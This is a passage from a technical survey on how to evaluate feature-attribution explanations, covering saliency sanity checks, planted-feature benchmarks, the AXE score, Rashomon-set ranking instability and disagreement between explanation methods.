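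Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to choose the reasons, for which the bank later filed a patent application. It groups related features into factors, such as credit history, and uses Baseline Shapley to divide the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile among them. The notice names the $k$ factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to choosing the notice $N$ with the highest value of

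$$\mathrm{Corr}_{D}\Bigl(s(x)-s(x^{\setminus D}),\ \frac{|N\cap D|}{k}\Bigr),$$

where $D$ is a random group of factors that take the reference profile's values, with the smallest and largest group sizes the most likely. The procedure is thus a variant of faithfulness correlation, and one can ask whether the law and its purposes support the choices in it.

They do support using a reference close to the approval threshold. The notice should explain why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and one purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short. An example method in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every feature.

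The way Shapley values divide joint effects is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values give the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with two reasons names the missed payments and the enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the record of credit use was a mistake, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

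Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in the original loan example, where neither income nor debt would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues do not offer a rule that handles both cases. They conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking still has to explain why dividing up joint effects should determine which reasons to give applicants.

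In the loan example, the applicant failed both conditions, so a notice that names only income violates the ban on leaving out a principal reason, however well it scores on sufficiency.

### Different questions or bad measurements?

The loan example is good evidence for Shanklin and colleagues' diagnosis. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness give opposite results for "income", even though the example involves no strange inputs, sampling or approximation. Better measurement could not reconcile them, because sufficiency measures whether income is enough for the refusal and comprehensiveness measures whether it is necessary.

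Their general argument, that differences between criteria cannot be measurement errors because each reconstruction reproduces its criterion exactly, is less convincing. A reconstruction that copies a criterion also copies its faults, including its reaction to half-grey photographs. Even a faulty set of scales defines a quantity exactly, namely the number it displays. They do allow that some choices, such as the values that replace removed features, may be a matter of measurement in some settings.

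For images, much of the trouble does seem to come from bad measurement. Which pixels mattered should not depend on whether the tester replaced them with grey or random colours. It is also hard to see how blurring an explanation without looking at the model could make it more faithful. A better way of filling the gaps raised the correlation between the rankings produced by removing the most important pixels first and the least important first from about 0 to 0.6, which should not have happened if the two orders simply tested different claims. Some of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate. Rong and colleagues note that a method can be especially good at finding irrelevant pixels, so perfect agreement might not be desirable.

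A tester can often tell the two problems apart. The metric is at fault if the ranking of two explanations changes with another sensible replacement value, or if a blurred or random map scores best. If the ranking is stable within each criterion but comprehensiveness and sufficiency still rank the explanations differently, the tester has to find out which claim the reader of the explanation will rely on.

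## Tests in which the right answer is known

A poor removal score may be the fault of the explanation or of the test, and researchers cannot tell which if they don't know the correct explanation. They can avoid this problem by preparing a case in which they know at least part of the answer. If they randomise a model's weights, a faithful explanation should normally change. If they plant a feature that any accurate model must use, the explanation should highlight it. They can also plant a misleading signal and test whether explanations reveal it to someone who does not know it is there.

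### Randomising the model

An edge detector marks sharp changes of brightness in a photograph. It often draws a convincing outline of the main object without using a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular explanation methods produce pictures very similar to an edge detector's, and they devised two tests of whether those methods depend on the model being explained.

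The first test starts from a trained network and its heatmap for one image. The tester replaces the weights of the output layer with random numbers, computes the heatmap again and compares it with the original. The tester then randomises the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. A variant randomises one layer at a time and keeps the learned weights in the others. The second test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it fits more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise and does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a properly trained network.

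Adebayo and colleagues ran the tests on a large photograph classifier and on small networks for handwritten digits and items of clothing. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which builds a coarse map from a network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and GradCAM maps together. The maps from both failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random.

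For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether the tester kept the signs of the scores. With signs, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but with absolute values it stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. This happens because the method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel's value and the reference. In a picture of a white digit on black, the background pixels are zero and score zero whatever the weights are, so every map shows the digit.

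### Whether the randomisation test is sound

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images biased the results. A picture of a digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit, so a faithful method may produce similar maps for a trained network and a random one if both respond to the digit. They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a different part of the picture than a random one. In one task, each picture paired an object from one group, such as an espresso, with an object from another, such as a baboon, and only the first group determined the label. The trained network's maps highlighted the espresso, while a random network's maps highlighted both halves of the picture. This held for guided backpropagation as well as for the plain gradient.

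Yona and Greenfeld present only example maps, but these are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate the existing methods. The original result still matters in practice because, on ordinary photographs, an engineer looking at guided backpropagation maps could not tell a trained network from a random one.

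Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One comes from the structural similarity index (SSIM), a common measure of how alike two images are. For patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it multiplies a comparison of their averages by the factor

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)+c},$$

where $c$ is a constant. If one map is pure noise, the expected covariance is zero and this factor is small. A method that outputs random noise therefore gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success.

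The other problem is that a randomised network keeps some of its structure. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers cannot use it, whether they are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave the grass blank in both cases. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one group of units has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size, and the stronger group's input to a randomly weighted unit is positive. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to that unit is at most about 3%. Some networks also have connections that carry signals around a layer. In one such network, randomising a late layer left the outputs closely correlated with the old ones, and the explanation barely changed, as it should have.

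A conflict between tests prompted the work by Binder and colleagues. Guided backpropagation did badly under randomisation but clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients when they replaced the highest-scoring patches of photographs with blurred copies. Removal scores are so unreliable that this conflict alone would not settle much. But the arguments about noise and surviving structure do not depend on it, and they support using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check, in which passing by a wider margin does not indicate a better method.

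*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two revised versions of the test. One uses repeated sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the similarity measure with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes once all the weights are random. A map of pure noise should no longer do well on the second version, because it is already about as complex as a map can be.

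Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights, and such maps can still highlight the wrong region.

### Planting a feature the model must use

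Testing whether a method highlights the right region requires knowing which region the model uses. Adding a watermark to every picture of one class is not enough, since the model may ignore the watermark and recognise the object. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built an early benchmark from data and models whose relative feature importance was supposed to be known. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, point out that such designs do not determine which features the model uses. They trained a model on another dataset of this kind, in which dogs and birds appeared on backgrounds that matched the label perfectly. The model did well with the animal alone, with the background alone and with both, so nobody could say that the background was the right answer.

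Zhou and colleagues randomly flip labels so that a model can reach high accuracy only by using a feature they add. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most $\max(r,1-r)$. With $r=0.5$, the original features are useless for predicting the label. Next, they alter each image according to its new label, for example by adding a watermark to the positive class. If a model reaches 95% accuracy on enough test images, it must be using the watermark.

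The region counted as correct has to include every place where an alteration could appear. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A model can recognise a negative image by the missing watermark at the top, in which case an explanation that highlights the empty top edge is correct.

The score is the share of all attribution that falls inside the correct region $F$:

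$$\mathrm{Attr\%}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|\phi_i|}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, with $r=0.5$ and one of five alterations: blur, brightness, hue, pixel noise or a watermark. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, and their scores should have been close to 100%. The researchers tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP. SHAP did best, but when the correct region covered 40% of the image, SHAP put an average of only 69% of its attribution there, compared with the 40% expected from a random map. The measure penalizes noisy maps because many tiny scores outside the region add up, but people reading the maps also have to ignore that noise.

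The networks' dependence on the planted feature grew during training, so the scores should have risen too. They rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. Methods also tended to detect the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so a map can mislead people about why a model gave a negative answer.

When $r$ is above 0.5, the original features carry some information, and the right answer becomes a range. Zhou and colleagues derive it by applying Shapley's formula to accuracy. A perfect classifier's accuracy is 0.5 with no features, 1 whenever the planted feature is present, and at most $r$ with the original features alone. The planted feature should therefore get at least $1.5-r$ of the credit, or 70% if $r=0.8$. Many of the maps fell outside the range, including SHAP's for alterations other than the watermark. This is weaker evidence than the results for $r=0.5$, because SHAP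 divides up a single output, and its axioms don't require the shares to match a division of accuracy.

Similar tests on text used beer reviews with random labels. Every article was changed to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The classifier exceeded 97% accuracy, so it must have relied on the articles. People often treat a network's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to an internal summary, as an explanation. But the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the attention. Models that first select a few words and then classify from those alone selected almost only articles. However, when only the articles in one half of each review were informative, these models sometimes also selected uninformative articles from the other half.

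In 2021, Bastings and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on text classifiers and found that how well an attribution method worked depended on the task and the planted signal. A ranking of methods from one such test may therefore not hold in another.

Synthetic benchmarks let testers control more of the case. XAI-Bench, which Liu and colleagues released in 2021, generates data from known distributions, so testers can compute quantities such as exact Shapley values. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses fully synthetic settings and acknowledges that they "may appear primitive" next to real data. OpenXAI, the source of the PGI and PGU scores, uses real tabular datasets but treats the coefficients of a logistic regression as the correct explanation of every prediction the model makes. That choice favours the plain gradient, which returns those coefficients, over Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP,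 which can score lower even when they correctly compute the different quantities they are designed to measure.

### Signals the tester does not know about

In all these tests, the tester knows where to look, but an engineer checking a medical model for hidden faults usually does not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the engineer's situation using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. To check whether a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They counted a model as contaminated if more than 85% of these images switched to the class that had carried the signal in training, and as clean if fewer than 10% switched for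 every signal and class.

They then compared heatmaps using SSIM. By their rule of thumb, values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The table gives their results for the hospital tag. The first two columns compare a model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column compares the contaminated and clean models' maps of untagged images.

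| Data and method | Contaminated model, tagged image | Clean model, tagged image | Both models, untagged image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| Hands, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Knees, gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Knees, Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Knees, guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
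| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Dogs, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.64 |

The maps highlight the tag whether or not the model relies on it. For dogs, the clean model's gradient map is closer to the ideal "tag only" map than the contaminated model's. An engineer would therefore learn very little from seeing the tag highlighted. No method reliably revealed blur, which was harder to detect than the tag.

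Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that an engineer who has only untagged images would get no warning from the maps. The last column supports this for guided backpropagation, whose maps of the two models are similar. For the other methods, the maps differ more, with similarity close to weak on the study's scale. But an engineer usually has only one model and nothing to compare it with, and could not tell from a difference between two maps that a hospital tag caused it.

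In the same study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated on a five-point scale whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that most influenced a prediction, or scores from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. A control group saw only predictions. Among participants who did not know about the planted signal, the median rating of a contaminated model was 3 with any kind of explanation and 4 without one. The explanations made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the model. Among those who had been warned, the median fell to 2 with TCAV and stayed at 3 with SmoothGrad.

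*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown signals. It too compares explanations from contaminated and clean models. A consistent difference shows that the explanations contain information about the fault, but someone with only the faulty model may still be unable to recognise it.

### Scoring explanations without an ideal answer

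Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object to comparing explanations with an ideal answer at all. If the tester fixes one answer per image, such as the region containing the dog, every model that recognises the dog should get the same explanation, even if one of them relies on the grass. If the tester fixes one answer per model, such as its coefficients, every case should get the same explanation. They propose three principles for a good score:

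- *Local contextualization.* The score should not always favour the same explanation when the case changes.
- *Model relativism.* The score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
- *On-manifold evaluation.* The score should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data.

They illustrate the first two with the model $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$. The benchmark scores they criticise check only whether an explanation has the right top features, order or signs. Any explanation that gives $x_1$ a larger positive value than $x_2$ therefore scores perfectly, and would still do so if the weights changed to 0.99 and 0.01, or to 0.99 and 0.98. This is a good objection to those scores, but a measure that compared the sizes of the numbers would avoid it. The argument also doesn't defeat Zhou and colleagues' design. When $r=0.5$, every accurate model has to use the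 planted feature, so it is right to expect the same answer for all of them.

Rawal and colleagues' own score, AXE, measures how well the features named as important predict the model's output. For each case, the tester:

1. takes the $n$ features with the largest absolute scores;
2. finds the $k$ cases in the dataset that are nearest when only those features count;
3. predicts the model's output for the original case from its outputs for these neighbours;
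4. checks whether the prediction is right.

The AXE score is the share of correct predictions over the dataset. The tester can repeat the procedure for each $n$ and take the area under the resulting curve.

The refused applicant described earlier has an income of 30 and a debt of 15. The nearest customers by income all earn about 30, and the model refuses them all, so an explanation that names income gives a correct prediction. Naming debt also gives a correct prediction if the nearest customers by debt all owe more than 10. AXE therefore resembles sufficiency, because it gives high scores to features that are enough to predict the decision, whether or not changing them would reverse it. Unlike the usual sufficiency score, it uses only real cases.

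Rawal and colleagues had to test AXE on cases with known answers. In one, the model's output depends only on whether $x_1$ is positive, and the data form four clusters around (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For the point (2, 2), AXE scores an explanation that names $x_1$ at about 1 and one that names $x_2$ at about 0.5. PGI scores both at zero until the noise is large enough to make $x_1$ negative, and many of the altered points then no longer resemble the data.

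Rawal and colleagues base their main test on an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2019. The attacker builds a model that decides by race or gender on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so the explanation identifies a harmless decoy feature. Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from one lending and two criminal-justice datasets. They then checked whether each score was better for explanations that identified the protected feature than for those that identified the decoy.

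| Score | Models for which it preferred the correct explanation |
|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 |
| PGU | 3 of 10 |

AXE scored the correct explanations between 0.955 and 1, and the decoys between 0.68 and 0.765. This clear gap depends on the decoy being a poor predictor of the decision. In the earlier model $f=x_1$, where $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, the nearest cases by $x_2$ are also the nearest by $x_1$, so AXE gives a perfect score to an explanation that names $x_2$, which the model ignores. If a lender's model used ethnicity and postcode predicted ethnicity almost perfectly, AXE could hardly distinguish the true explanation from a harmless-looking one that named postcode.

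A January 2026 follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, applies the argument to choosing between models that predict about equally well. It reuses the 2025 results, so it adds a new interpretation but no independent confirmation. In the follow-up, model relativism requires explanations to show differences between such models, while on-manifold evaluation requires them to ignore differences that appear only on unrealistic inputs. These requirements can conflict. The only information AXE uses about a model is its outputs on the dataset, so if two models agree on every case there, any given explanation gets the same score for both, even if one model reads $x_1$ and the other reads its copy. Rawal and colleagues accordingly claim that AXE can distinguish models that make different predictions. To distinguish models that agree on all the data,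 the tester has to inspect the models or try inputs outside the data, which on-manifold evaluation rules out.

### From planted cases to natural ones

Planted cases are unusually easy because the model relies on one strong signal, usually in one place, whereas an ordinary model combines many weak and correlated features. They also lose their main advantage, a known right answer, as they become more realistic. Once Zhou and colleagues let the original features carry information, they could no longer say exactly how much attribution the planted feature should get.

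Failure on a planted case is more informative than success. If a method misses a signal on which a model depends entirely, there is little reason to expect it to find a fainter one. Finding a watermark is evidence that a method can find watermarks and similar marks, but it may be weak evidence that the method can find other signals. SHAP, for example, did better with watermarks than with other alterations, and methods generally had difficulty with blur.

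Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" in which developers, before explaining the real model, train others that are certain to use known features and check that the explanations highlight them. The false alarms over hospital tags are a reason to include clean models too. A hospital could train one network that relies on a tag and one that does not, then ask its staff to tell them apart from the heatmaps. If the staff cannot, they should not be reassured when a heatmap of the real network highlights no tag. Even if they can, the real network may rely on a signal that nobody thought to plant. Badgeley and colleagues found in 2019 that a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner, which need not leave a mark in any one part of the image for a heatmap to highlight.

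## Stability under retraining and agreement between methods

For an ordinary model, an engineer has no correct explanation to check against, but can compare two explanations. The second can come from a nearly identical input, a retrained model, or a different method applied to the same prediction. A mismatch means something different in each case. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) groups earlier studies similarly, by whether the input, the model or the explanation method's settings change.

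### Nearby inputs

An early measure for nearby inputs comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. It divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, and takes the largest value within a small distance $\varepsilon$:

$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

This is a local Lipschitz ratio. For categorical data, where tiny changes are meaningless, the maximum runs over cases in the test data instead. No particular value counts as good, so the ratio is useful only for comparing methods.

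Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested LIME, SHAP and five methods designed for neural networks. In one example, a network gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and an almost indistinguishable copy 0.7307, yet the gradient maps for the two images looked very different. LIME and SHAP were generally less robust than the gradient-based methods.

Part of the instability comes from the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the ratio for SmoothGrad, and for a variant of LIME, is at most $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the model's steepest gradient and $\sigma$ is the amount of noise the method adds. More noise makes the explanation more robust but also makes it describe a wider region. The guarantees for SHAP and other methods in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction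 Functions* also depend on how smooth the model is.

Correct explanations can also have a high ratio. The lender that requires an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10 would refuse two applicants with debts of 15 and incomes of 39.9 and 40.1. With the approved customer (50, 5) as the reference, the first applicant's Shapley values are −1/2 for each feature, and the second's are 0 for income and −1 for debt. The ratio is about 3.5, and it grows without limit as the two incomes approach 40 from either side. But the explanations should differ, because the first applicant fails both conditions and the second fails only the debt condition. A method that gave every applicant the same scores would have a perfect ratio of 0. Robustness is therefore a poor goal by itself, and Fokkema and colleagues proved that it can also conflict with recourse.

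### The same method on retrained models

Training usually involves randomness in the initial weights, the order of the data, or the rows used to train each decision tree. Two runs can therefore produce different models that predict about equally well. The set of all such models for a task is called its Rashomon set.

To measure stability under retraining, a tester can train many models and compute each feature's overall importance in each one, often as the average absolute SHAP value over a set of cases. The flip rate for two features $j$ and $k$ is the share of models that rank them in the less common order. It is 0% if all the models agree and 50% if they split evenly.

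In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads trained 50 models on a well-known breast-cancer dataset. The flip rate was 48% for two features with a correlation of 0.98, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei. Published studies had reported an order for these two features as if it were a finding about the disease.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only one source of randomness in each pool: the initial weights, the order of the data or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). They then compared attributions between pairs of networks for inputs that both classified the same way. On tabular data, changing the initial weights generally produced the least overlap among the top features, while on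 images the three sources differed less. A larger Rashomon set (the set of good models) did not necessarily mean less agreement between explanations, so its size is a poor guide to how much they vary.

Changing the type of model can affect an explanation more than changing the random seed. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP rankings for models that made the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Models of the same type agreed well, but tree-based and linear models often did not. In one example, both types rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason was prior convictions for the tree-based model and age for the linear one. A linear model cannot represent an interaction, such as experience counting for more among educated people, so it spreads the effect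 over separate features.

"The same predictions" here means the same yes-or-no decisions. One model might give a defendant a 51% risk and the other 99%, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the underlying scores.

The strong agreement within a type is consistent with the 48% flip rate, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of ten features still leaves a rank correlation of 0.988. A high correlation shows that the rankings are similar overall, but the top feature can still differ, which matters to an applicant whose refusal letter names only that feature.

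### Why no total ranking is both faithful and stable

Caraker and colleagues prove that better software cannot remove this problem. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, where $\phi_j(f)$ is the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$, and define three properties:

- Faithful: the ranking puts $j$ above $k$ whenever $\phi_j(f)>\phi_k(f)$.
- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model $f$.
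- Total: for every pair of features, the ranking puts one above the other.

The paper proves that no ranking can be stable, total and faithful to every model if, for any two features $j$ and $k$ in a correlated group, one model gives $j$ the higher score and another gives $k$ the higher score. This condition, which the paper calls the Rashomon property, is the theorem's only assumption. The paper calls totality "completeness", but this is unrelated to the requirement that scores sum to the output.

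The proof is easiest to follow with two models that always make the same predictions. Suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and let $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$. Under independent removal, all the credit goes to $x_1$ in $f$ and to $x_2$ in $g$. A stable total ranking must put the same feature first for both models. If that feature is $x_1$, the ranking is not faithful to $g$, where $x_2$ has the higher score. If it is $x_2$, the ranking is not faithful to $f$ for the same reason. The general proof applies these steps to the two models that the Rashomon property supplies, and the authors checked it in the proof assistant Lean.

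Conditional removal avoids the conflict for exact copies, because both features get equal scores in both models, but it doesn't avoid it for imperfect copies. If the two features are standard normal variables with correlation $\rho$, and both equal 1, conditional removal in $f$ gives $1-\rho/2$ to $x_1$ and $\rho/2$ to $x_2$. In $g$ the scores are swapped, so the two models again rank the features differently whenever $\rho$ is below 1.

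A second theorem shows why the Rashomon property is common. Suppose that swapping two features leaves the joint distribution of the data and the outcome unchanged. If a model gives the two features different scores, as $0.7x_1+0.3x_2$ does, swapping its inputs produces a new model, in this case $0.3x_1+0.7x_2$. The new model has the same average error, but the two features' scores are swapped.

This argument does not depend on correlation, so it also covers independent features that are equally useful. Correlation allows the differences in weight to be large. If the outcome is $x_1+x_2$ and the features are independent, an accurate linear model must give both a weight near 1, so a flip reflects a trivial difference. If the features are copies of each other, any two weights that sum to 2 are equally accurate, including 2 and 0.

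Correlation between features is not enough to make their ranking flip. In data from the lender Lending Club, borrowers' ages and the lengths of their credit histories had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs, because age contributed about three times as much as credit history length. Their headline claim that no ranking works "under collinearity" is too broad, because the features must also be about equally useful for their ranking to flip.

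The impossibility theorem assumes only the Rashomon property, but other results in the work need more assumptions. One result, derived for boosted trees, which add many small decision trees in sequence, is that one of two correlated features gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of the other. This formula assumes, among other things, that importance is proportional to how often the trees split on a feature. At $\rho=0.9$ it predicts a split-count ratio of 5.3, but the measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth.

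### How often rankings flip, and what averaging costs

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets to see how common the problem is. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. By this standard, 52 datasets (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

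The survey calls 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models are too few to catch many unstable pairs. A pair with a true flip rate of 10% would cross the threshold only 32% of the time. But a pair with a true rate of 5% would wrongly cross it 7.5% of the time, and one such error is enough to make the whole dataset count as unstable. With 20 independent pairs of this kind, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 79%. This may account for part of the high figure for datasets with many features. The survey shows that flips are widespread on benchmark data, but not that most important features change places.

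Fixing the random seed makes the ranking repeatable but does not remove the underlying instability. Boosted trees trained without random sampling gave identical rankings in all 50 runs. But when the models were instead trained on different rows of data, 45 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 67 when the training procedure did the sampling.

Their remedy, DASH, averages each feature's importance over about 25 separately trained models. On artificial data, this reduced flips between correlated features considerably:

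| Method | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 16.4% | 18.7% |
| Repeated SHAP estimates for one model | 16.2% | 16.1% | 18.8% |
| Average over 25 models | 3.8% | 3.1% | 3.7% |

These figures do not support the claim in the work's summary that the flip rate is below 1% with 25 models. For the perimeter and area of the cell nuclei, the rate was still 29.8%. The number of models needed for a 5% flip rate is about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap in importance between the features and $\sigma$ is the spread of that gap across models. For this pair, the formula gives about 120 models. As the gap approaches zero, the number needed grows without limit.

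The method therefore has to report some features as tied and give up a total ranking. Two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the method uses a statistical test and counts features as tied if the average gap is less than about two standard errors. A tie is a sensible answer for two copies of the same measurement.

*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) also suggests that averaging can help, even when it covers only a small part of the Rashomon set. The paper compared feature rankings from the best tree and the best 100 trees with rankings from at least 10,000 near-optimal trees. On a banking dataset, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1) was −0.22 for the best tree and 0.64 for the best 100. On a diabetes dataset, it rose from 0.71 for the best tree to 0.89 for the best 100.

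Averaging has a second drawback, which matters more to an individual. The average of $f=x_1$ and $g=x_2$ gives each feature half the credit, but if the lender uses $f$, then $x_2$ had no part in the decision. In a simulation by Caraker and colleagues, 43.2% of 6,602 refused loan applicants would have received a different main reason depending on which of 25 models the lender used. Averaging made the main reason the same every time, with ties between income features in 12.3% of cases. But American law requires reasons that describe the factors the lender scored, and a lender using one of the 25 models never scored the applicant with the other 24. Caraker and colleagues recommend using the single model's importance scores, with a warning about instability, to debug a model in use. The same advice seems right for refusal letters.

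### Different methods on the same prediction

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) began *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* by asking 25 data scientists what they counted as disagreement between explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods could not be compared, and instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

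The researchers turned these answers into measures. If $T_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in explanation $a$, then

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}.$$

Sign agreement counts only the shared features whose scores have the same sign, and rank agreement counts only those in the same position. Suppose one explanation scores income −5, debt −3 and age 2, while another scores them −4, −2 and −3. For $k=3$, feature agreement is 1, sign agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 1/3.

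Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. They ran the comparison on records of criminal defendants (7 features) and German loan applicants (20 features), and on news sentences and photographs.

- *Defendants.* For a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several cases. Feature agreement looked better, but the researchers took the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets share at least three features, and random sets would score 0.71 on average.
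- *News.* Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods.
- *Photographs.* LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole segments of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had one of 0.001.

On the tabular data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. This is expected, because the gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different quantities even on a linear model, so their rankings can differ without either being wrong.

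Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checking that both methods explain the same output with the same features, use the same removal rule and reference, and have a small approximation error before treating a disagreement as real. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements to differences in how methods remove features and credit interactions, and looks for regions of the input space where the explanations agree. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, points out that settings within one method also matter.

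That study also warns that methods can agree and all be wrong. For the earlier function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient and SmoothGrad with a little noise both give zero at $x=2$, although the feature accounts for the whole output. Using several methods is therefore weak protection if they fail in the same way.

Krishna and colleagues also asked 25 researchers and practitioners to choose between conflicting explanations. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, but chose gradient times input in only 7.0% of those that involved that method. They often said they chose a method because of its theory, because it was published recently, or because its explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their work. Seven of them relied on personal rules such as a favourite method, five had no clear way to decide,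 and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The often-quoted figure that 86% of practitioners have no principled way to resolve disagreements comes from the first two groups, which make up 12 of these 14 people.

### Metamorphic tests on equally good models

Comparing explanations only with one another cannot show which of them fits its model. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) adds a check on behaviour. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output is unknown. The tester changes the input and checks whether the original and new outputs are related as expected.

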